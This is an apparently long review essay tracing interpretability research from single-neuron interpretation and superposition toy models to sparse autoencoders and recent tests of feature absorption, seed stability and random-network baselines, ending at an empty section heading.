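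In 2013, researchers usually interpreted a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for something they had in common. If φ(*x*) is the activation vector for image *x*, these are the images with the highest values of φ(*x*) · *eᵢ*, where *eᵢ* is the axis of neuron *i*. That year, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues replaced *eᵢ* with a random direction *v*. The top images for random directions seemed to have just as much in common, both in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a network for photographs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in its individual neurons.

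This was a serious challenge to the practice of interpreting neurons, but the test was weak. Similar images tend to have similar activation vectors, so the few images that score highest along almost any direction will resemble one another. The labels were also loose. The researchers described one neuron as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and most directions can be described this way if the label lists enough alternatives.

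Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the inspection of top images with a count. They assembled a dataset in which people had marked the location of objects, parts, materials, colours and other things, 1,197 concepts in all. For each neuron (here a filter), they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared those places with each concept's labels:

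*IoU = area in both / area in either*

If a neuron marks 100 pixels, a lamp covers 160, and the two areas share 10, the score is 10 / 250 = 0.04. The researchers counted a neuron as a detector if its score over the whole dataset exceeded 0.04, a lenient threshold. They also asked people whether the automatic labels described what the neurons responded to. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that people had written.

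They then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of that layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original, though it should have matched about as many if concepts lay in most directions, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. The number of matched concepts fell as the rotation grew. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, reports significant drops in two more AlexNets trained on different images.

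The rotation test is the better of the two because it checks each direction against fixed labels across a whole dataset. It shows that training aligns concepts with neurons much more than chance would. But random directions are a weak baseline, and neurons could outperform them and still be worse than well-chosen directions.

Klindt and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to choose directions in an early layer of a later image network, then measured how similar the five images that activated each one most were to each other. The chosen directions scored higher than the neurons, even when the algorithm worked only with neurons that already scored well. Their measure relies on top images, as the 2013 test did, so it can't be compared directly with the count of concepts.

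### Selective neurons and their importance

Even if a neuron has a clear meaning, the network may not need it. Morcos and colleagues tested this by ablation. They scored each neuron's class selectivity as

*selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)*

where *μ_max* is its average activation for the class that excites it most and *μ_rest* its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. They then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network became.

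Selective neurons were no more important than the others. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective filters tended to do less harm, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. Removing neurons also did more damage to networks that had memorised random labels than to networks that had learned real patterns. The researchers warned that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading.

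That claim goes further than their results, as they partly acknowledged, because they measured selectivity for classes, not features. A neuron that detects curves helps with many classes, so it would get a low score however precise it was. The drop in overall accuracy is also a crude measure, because a neuron that matters only for recognising lamps will hardly affect an average over hundreds of classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts the effect of removing a neuron on overall accuracy, but found that removing one neuron can considerably reduce accuracy on particular classes, and that selectivity helps predict this.

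In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos complained that much work on single neurons relied on attractive pictures and never stated what result would count against it. Their example of an untestable claim is that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function. A better claim predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It also includes an alternative, which is that if the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a "curve" direction that doesn't line up with any neuron should do more damage.

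Ablation is limited because it removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. They also described an experiment of their own that avoids this problem. They trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity and found that the networks did about as well, and sometimes better. This shows that networks can perform well without selective neurons, though a network trained in the ordinary way may still use the ones it has.

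### Zoom In

Also in 2020, a group at OpenAI published the most influential defence of looking closely at small parts of a network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, had spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, which are often single neurons.
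- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

Olah and colleagues modelled their three claims on three claims about cells that biology textbooks attribute to Schwann in 1839. The first was that the cell is the unit of living things, and the second was that it is both a distinct entity and a building block. The third, that cells form from scratch much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues used it to argue that a bold claim can be worth making even if it turns out to be false. Their own third claim had the least support. They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image networks, and they described this evidence as anecdotal.

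Their evidence for curve detectors was much better, and it answers several of Leavitt and Morcos's complaints. Images that they optimised to excite these neurons contained curves, as did the photographs that excited the neurons most. When they rotated a curve, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the next in the family started. The weights from the previous layer connected each neuron to smaller curve detectors arranged along a curve, and later neurons used the output to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set all the weights by hand according to their explanation and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

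The curve detectors also fit the population view fairly well. Each has one preferred orientation, as neurons in the motor cortex do, and together they cover the full circle. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) searched automatically for such shared dimensions in the first two layers of InceptionV1. One standard method found all seven they expected, such as the angle of an edge or the contrast between green and purple. But they had derived the expected list from Olah and colleagues' study of individual neurons, so the two approaches depended on each other in this case.

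Some neurons in InceptionV1 had more than one meaning. One, which the researchers labelled 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether these shared some subtle property, but the optimised images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. They called such neurons polysemantic. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already reported a similar case, a neuron whose optimised image was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight has to stand for 25 possible connections.

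The researchers found a possible explanation by tracing how the network detected cars. A neuron in one of the later layers detected them by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The researchers expected the next layer to have a car detector too, but the car neuron's output seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected other things, particularly dogs. They called this arrangement superposition. Since cars and dogs rarely appear at the same place in a picture, a later layer could still distinguish them, and the network would need one fewer neuron.

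The explanation is appealing, but the essay supports it with one example and a plausible reason, and doesn't test whether later layers recover the car signal. Although the essay found most neurons understandable, in 2020 these examples gave people a reason to doubt that the neuron was the right unit. In 2026 researchers returned to the examples and interpreted them differently.

### Two claims under one name

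Papers on interpretability often conflate Cajal's neuron doctrine with Barlow's. Klindt and colleagues, for example, open with "Cajal's *single neuron doctrine*" and its application to perception, which they summarise as the hypothesis that individual sensory neurons encode individually meaningful features. Cajal did not claim this, and by their own account the idea dates from the early 1950s, almost twenty years after his death.

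Different evidence bears on Cajal's claim and Barlow's. Electron micrographs could confirm Cajal's claim, but they can't show that a cell represents a face. Gap junctions complicate Cajal's claim but don't affect Barlow's. An artificial neuron that responds to both cats and cars is evidence against only Barlow's claim.

Preferring directions to neurons is closer to the population doctrine in neuroscience than to Golgi's view that the nervous system is a continuous network rather than a set of separate cells. Treating the claim that neurons are separate cells and the claim that they are units of meaning as one claim obscures this difference. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites Saxena and Cunningham, along with Mante's work on monkeys, in support of directions as the functional unit. Those neuroscientists reject the single neuron as the unit of meaning, but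 they record from separate nerve cells and do not dispute Cajal's anatomy.

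## 2021 to 2024: superposition and learned features

Olah and colleagues had found most neurons in their image network understandable, but language models were harder. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic worked out in detail how a small transformer with only attention layers computes its output. The same approach failed when they added a single MLP layer, because they had no good way to divide that layer into parts. In 2022 they proposed superposition as the reason, and by 2024 much of the field had replaced neurons as the unit of analysis with features learned by a second network.

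### Five features in two dimensions

To find out whether training can produce superposition, with more features than neurons in overlapping directions, Elhage and colleagues built toy models whose features they chose themselves. The input is a list *x* of *n* features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer than *n* hidden numbers and then has to rebuild it:

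*h = Wx*

*x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)*

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction for feature *i*. To recover the feature's value, the network takes the dot product of *h* with that direction, adds entry *i* of the bias vector *b*, and applies ReLU. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the squared error.

The researchers trained such networks with five features and two hidden dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and did not represent the other three. When all five were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, the network represented all of them, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

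The pentagon is easy to check by hand. Its five features, F1 to F5, have directions of length 1, each 72° from the next. The dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions 144° apart. In this example, every bias is −0.31 and every active feature has the value 1.

| Active features | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
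| F1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 and F2 (72° apart) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 and F3 (144° apart) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only F1 is active, its reading is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The bias cancels the 0.31 that leaks into F2 and F5, and ReLU sets the negative totals for F3 and F4 to zero, so only F1 has a nonzero reading. That reading is too low, but with vectors of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a single active feature has a reading of about 1.

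F1 and F2 also read correctly when both are active, since each adds 0.31 to the other's reading and the bias subtracts 0.31. When F1 and F3 are active together, each lowers the other's reading by 0.81. After the bias, that leaves 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so ReLU sets both readings to 0. F2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so it reads 0.31 after the bias although it is not active.

Five of the ten possible pairs are 144° apart, so this network gives the wrong output for half of all pairs. No other bias would fix this, because each feature needs a bias of −0.62 or lower for its output to stay at zero when both its neighbours are active, but a bias above −0.19 for its output to be nonzero when it is active alongside a feature 144° away.

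Whether this matters depends on how often such pairs occur. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the others. Any one feature is then active alone (1 − *p*)/*p* times as often as any one of the misread pairs is. At *p* = 0.05 the ratio is 19 to 1, and three extra features are worth an occasional mistake. At *p* = 0.5 the two are equally common, and mistakes are too frequent for the pentagon to be a good design.

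Which features occur together also matters. When Elhage and colleagues made certain features always appear together, the trained networks tended to give them perpendicular directions, so they did not interfere with each other. Features that never appeared together were more likely to share space. This fits the guess about cars and dogs in *Zoom In*.

Spaces with more dimensions have room for far more almost-perpendicular directions, but the number of features that can be active at once is still limited. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, studied this readout for features that are either on or off. They proved that with *n* features in *d* dimensions and well-spread directions, it almost always identifies the active features if their number is well below *d* / log *n*. If it has to work for every possible combination, the limit is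 only about √*d*. In one of their examples, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and any two directions overlap by either 1/7 or −1/7. By their formula, the readout with a suitable bias can identify any three active features but not every set of four, though they also show a set of six that it reads correctly.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The pentagon has no polysemantic neurons because its two hidden dimensions have no privileged basis. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained the network to compute the absolute value of each feature. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so a network with 40 neurons can do this for 20 features. When trained on 100 rarely active features, the network represented more than 40 of them.

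Some neurons in these networks represented one feature and others many. Commonly, a neuron had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for a few others. Nearly all of its strongest activations came from the main feature, and only its weaker activations came from a visible mix of features. Researchers often judged neurons by the inputs that activated them most strongly, which would lead them to conclude wrongly that such a neuron had a single meaning.

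These experiments show that superposition can make neurons polysemantic, but not that it is the reason neurons are polysemantic in a real language model. Superposition is one hypothesis to explain that observation.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of another cause of polysemantic neurons. A network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and receives four equally common inputs, A to D, one at a time. Each input leads to a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts that case perfectly but has to guess among three tokens for the others, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron that fires for two inputs, although no directions overlap.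 The researchers had also trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

A network may also represent few features but use directions that don't line up with its neurons. To multiply *x* by *y*, for instance, it can use the identity *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4. A neuron that helps compute the first square responds to both *x* and *y*, so it may seem to have two meanings even though the network has only two features to represent. Or a neuron may track a single thing that the researcher has no concept for. Someone who had never heard of entropy might find a neuron that responds to heat and to the mixing of gases, and call it polysemantic.

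Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, as in the pentagon or in a residual stream that holds more features than it has dimensions.

The evidence from real language models was mixed. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 properties of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using classifiers limited to a few neurons, sometimes just one. In the early layers, single neurons responded to many unrelated phrases, but a few of them together could identify a phrase such as "social security", as superposition predicts. The middle layers contained neurons that seemed to be dedicated to one broad property, such as whether the text is Python code. The researchers had no method that could establish that these neurons had only one meaning, so they did not claim this conclusively. Even so, their results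 suggest that neurons may be useful units in some parts of a model.

### Automated explanations of neurons

A language model has far too many neurons for people to inspect one by one. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to do this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The idea came from Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* and would defend neurons again in 2026. The researchers gave GPT-4 texts marked with a neuron's activations and had it write a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. They scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations.

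OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. A neuron's explanation may score low because the neuron has many meanings or one that is hard to put into words. GPT-4 may also have missed a simple explanation that a person would have found, since its explanations were worse than those people wrote. The explanations covered only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the output.

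Even the high scores were weaker evidence for the explanations than they seemed, because many of the test texts were those that activated the neuron most, and the rest were random texts on which a selective neuron is usually inactive. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that such a test mainly measures whether an explanation can be used to distinguish strong activations from none. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to the same explanations. One checked whether a neuron activates on all texts that refer to the stated concept and on no others, and the other checked whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little effect on how the model handled the stated concepts.

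### The sparse autoencoder

One solution to superposition is to work out the overlapping directions after training, as Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) became the standard tool for this. It is used to reverse the process in the toy model, which turns a long list of features into a short vector, by taking a short vector from a real network and recovering the list.

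Let *a* be an activation vector. The first half, the encoder, computes a feature activation *fᵢ* for each of *F* features, usually many more than *a* has entries:

*fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · a + cᵢ)*

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction *dᵢ* per feature, each multiplied by its activation:

*â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F*

Together the directions *dᵢ* form a dictionary. Training adjusts *e*, *c*, *d* and *b* to minimise the average of

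*‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss for every active feature. The researcher chooses the penalty's weight λ. Without a penalty, an autoencoder with so many features could copy its input perfectly without revealing anything about it. The penalty includes the lengths ‖*dᵢ*‖ because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

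Using the penalty amounts to assuming that the explanation with the least total activation is the right one. In the pentagon, the vectors for F1 and F3 add up to 0.62 times the vector for F2. If features can be active to any degree, the same vector could mean that F1 and F3 are both fully active or that F2 is active at 0.62. The penalty is 2λ for the first explanation and 0.62λ for the second, so the autoencoder chooses F2. That is a sensible guess if features are rarely active together, but it is wrong when F1 and F3 are both active.

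For the same reason, the penalty can merge features. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions are always active together, each with strength 1. Listing them separately gives a penalty of 2λ, but a single direction halfway between them, with strength √2, rebuilds the vector just as well with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The penalty also makes measured strengths too low. For a lone feature with true strength 1 and a direction of length 1, the loss at measured strength *f* is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = 1 − λ/2.

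Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder over stronger mathematical methods for finding sparse explanations because a very powerful method might extract features that the network itself cannot access. An autoencoder's encoder works much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at extracting features as the network is. This argument is reasonable, but the loss doesn't measure how the network uses a feature, so an autoencoder can score well by describing patterns that don't affect the network's output.

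### Towards Monosemanticity

Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on the MLP activations from 8 billion tokens. Most of their analysis concerns the autoencoder with 4,096 features.

One of its features responded to Arabic script. Such text made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way, and the neuron whose activations matched the feature best responded to a mixture of languages other than English. Superposition is a plausible explanation for this mixture, because a text is rarely in two languages at once, so the languages can share a neuron.

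To compare typical features with typical neurons, one of the researchers rated 162 of them without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the full range of activations, so that a neuron would not score well just because its strongest activations looked clean. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In an automated test, Claude used a short description of each feature or neuron to judge which next tokens it makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

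The gap in the ratings is too large to attribute to a single rater. But in a dictionary with eight times as many features as there are neurons, each feature can represent something much narrower, which makes it easier to describe. The dictionary with 512 features would have made a fairer comparison.

The team also measured how much of the MLP layer's work the dictionary captured by replacing the real activations with the reconstructed ones and checking the model's prediction error. The replacement raised the error by only 21% as much as removing the layer entirely, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's benefit. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%, but it had 256 features per neuron.

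As a control, they shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the result. The resulting dictionary contained many features that responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and others that they could not interpret. Training the original model had therefore created structure that the text alone does not explain. But because an autoencoder can find some interpretable features even in a scrambled network, an interpretable feature is by itself weak evidence of learned structure.

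Anthropic drew the bold conclusion from a one-layer model that there were "better units of analysis than individual neurons" and that the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, this time on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

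The best-known feature was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Such experiments show that a direction can influence the output, but they use a strength that never occurs in ordinary use.

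Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the autoencoder had just rediscovered neurons. For 82% of randomly sampled features, no neuron in any earlier layer had activations that correlated above 0.3 with the feature's. But the residual stream adds up the output of all earlier layers, so a single neuron is unlikely to match a direction in it. The correlations don't show whether a small group of neurons would. In samples of 100 each, features were also easier to explain than neurons.

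The dictionaries were also far from complete. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A concept was much more likely to have its own feature if it appeared often in the training text. The researchers estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion working features.

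### Learned features and Golgi's stain

A sparse autoencoder helps researchers in much the same way as Golgi's stain helped anatomists, by leaving out most of the material so that the rest is visible. The stain colors only a small fraction of nerve cells, so an anatomist can trace them. An autoencoder describes each token with a few hundred active features out of millions, few enough for a person to read through.

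Neither Golgi's stain nor dictionary learning can establish by itself that the parts it reveals are the ones that matter. Golgi and Cajal looked at similar black-stained cells and disagreed about whether the cell was a unit of function. Similarly, finding a clear feature doesn't show that the model uses it, or that the part of the activations the dictionary fails to reconstruct is unimportant. The stain seems to pick cells at random, while a dictionary favours common concepts over rare ones.

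Anatomists could check the silver stain against an unrelated method, as Cajal did when he used methylene blue to check dendritic spines. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and found an Arabic feature there too. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, which is useful evidence that the feature is not an accident of one training run. But they used the same kind of autoencoder both times, which is more like staining a second brain with silver than changing the dye. Their ablations were a more independent check, because the autoencoder had no information about the model's output.

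Nerve cells exist whether or not anyone stains them, and using more silver might stain more cells but would not split one into several. The features in a dictionary, however, are fitted to the data and depend on how many the researcher allows and how strong the sparsity penalty is. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest.

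Bricken and colleagues had seen the same splitting in their small model and did not think it made the features arbitrary. Their 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while their 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One of the three preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third made no sense at first, but the researchers found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction they had not thought to look for. They suspected that a model has a large set of true features in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. They left open whether networks are fundamentally made of features or features are just a convenient description, and later tests exposed failures that made the question harder to ignore.

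## 2024 to 2026: tests of whether learned features are real parts

If the features a sparse autoencoder learns are real parts of a network, they should not depend much on choices such as the autoencoder's dictionary size or random initialization. From 2024, researchers tested this by varying those choices. They also applied sparse autoencoders to untrained networks and checked whether the features helped with practical tasks.

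### Dictionary size

Splitting does little harm by itself. One dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has separate features for words that start with a capital L and words that start with a lower-case l, and anyone who wants the general feature can combine them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a worse problem in the same collection of dictionaries. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead.

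The "short" feature had replaced the main "starts with S" feature on this word, an effect the researchers called absorption. Its direction had a "starts with S" component only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting it to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other feature did. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of its direction, setting the feature to zero did almost no damage.

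The sparsity penalty causes the "starts with S" feature to stay inactive on "short". On that word, one feature that combines both directions incurs a smaller penalty than two separate features, as long as the "starts with S" feature is inactive. The penalty is the same either way on every other S-word, so training leads to the version with this exception. The sparsity penalty also merges features that always occur together.

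Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They then found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and changing a dictionary's size or sparsity did not seem to be enough to eliminate it. So a feature that seems to detect deception in every example someone inspects could still miss cases that a narrower feature has absorbed.

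Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size gives the right list of features. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that the units do not break down into smaller ones.

Researchers tested whether a small dictionary was complete by adding features from a larger one, a method they called stitching. If the reconstruction error fell, the small dictionary had lacked that information. If it rose, the dictionaries overlapped and the sum counted something twice, so the researchers swapped the overlapping features instead of adding them. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used the similarity of the features' directions as a guide. In GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close counterpart in a dictionary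 of 768. On text where one of these features, which responded to "make sure", was active, the small dictionary's error rose by about twice as much as the larger one's.

Enlarging a small dictionary is not enough, because larger dictionaries also combine features. For example, six features are enough to describe three colours and three shapes, but each coloured shape then needs two active features. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature per coloured shape, so the sparsity penalty favours it even though "blue square" is not a basic part.

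Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. This meta-dictionary had 2,304 entries and described each of 49,152 features with about four of them. The entries for a feature that responds to Albert Einstein include ones for scientists, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's entries, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

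That is good evidence that many features have describable parts, but the meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-dictionary also has a sparsity penalty, so its entries may not be atomic. Leask and colleagues did not claim to have found the canonical units, and were unsure whether any exist. They advised people to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task.

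Matryoshka autoencoders offer a partial technical remedy. They train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, so that the smaller ones must also work alone. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought this had substantially reduced both absorption and unwanted combinations. That would make features better detectors, but researchers still have to choose the dictionary sizes.

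### Random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders of the same size on the same activations from the same model, in the same order, and changed only the random initialization. An algorithm paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

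In Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42% of 32,768 features were shared between training runs. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which is evidence against the hope that scale would lead to a single correct list of features.

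Many unshared features still had clear meanings, so a clear description does not indicate that a feature will reappear in another run. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its closest match in the other run was almost unrelated.

The problem is partly due to the type of autoencoder. Most of these runs used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older ReLU design. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs on GPT-2. Only 0.3% of the features in a ReLU dictionary were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5% of other runs, compared with almost 10% in a TopK dictionary with a similar number of active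 features. But the ReLU dictionary explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89% for TopK.

In their main experiment, the most thorough test of random starts so far, they trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, and just over half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. Features reappeared more often than in Paulo and Belrose's work, but this experiment used a small model and dictionaries of only 16,384 features.

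The unstable features also mattered less. They are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a rarely active feature could matter a great deal on the few texts that involve it.

Gerasimov and colleagues also suggest why some features fail to recur. Many different pairs of directions can describe the same points in a plane equally well, so two runs can find the same plane but divide it into different features. They tested this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred almost every time. In GPT-2, the unstable features also differed between runs but spanned a similar space. This does not prove that all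 unstable features arise this way, but where they do, the space is reproducible and the individual features depend on how a particular autoencoder divided it.

Features with similar directions may still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effects of removing each feature in a matched pair from a vision model. The share of pairs with similar effects rises between the sixth and eleventh layers. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations and found that matched features had an average similarity of only about 0.35, although its measure of how localised the causal effects are stayed stable when the network was retrained.

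### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it should have no learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In some copies they replaced every weight with noise of the same mean and variance, and in others they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

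A language model described 100 features from each dictionary and then used the descriptions to predict where the features were active. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Several standard measures of reconstruction were similar too. In the smaller models, the randomised copies scored lower, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier result in a one-layer model.

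Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the structure comes from the text. Concepts in language are sparse, so the input vectors may already be sparse mixtures, *x = Dz*, where *z* has few non-zero entries. Multiplying such a vector by any matrix *W* gives *Wx = (WD)z*, which changes the directions but not *z*, so an autoencoder can still recover *z*. The other is that random networks make their inputs sparser. When the researchers passed unstructured noise through a random two-layer network, an autoencoder could describe the output with fewer active features than the input. They found some support for both explanations and did not decide between them.

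In dictionaries from the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas features from the randomised models mostly responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues concluded that the usual scores do not capture this difference. They stated explicitly that they were not claiming autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

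Recurrence across runs is a better test of learned features than explanation scores are. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, although many features still had convincing explanations. Training GPT-2 therefore produces structure that autoencoders find repeatedly.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model alone and randomised the dictionary instead. In one version they fixed its directions at random values. In a softer version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They compared both with ordinary dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B:

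| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Softly fixed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look because the softly fixed directions are not very random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the rule leaves a lot of room to learn. With fully fixed directions, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Classifying text from a single feature hardly suffered even then, probably because some of the 73,728 features will match almost any topic by chance.

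Korznikov and colleagues also built data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, nearly all of them common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. They describe their work as a criticism of the measures people use, not a judgment of the method.

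### Neurofibrils as a precedent

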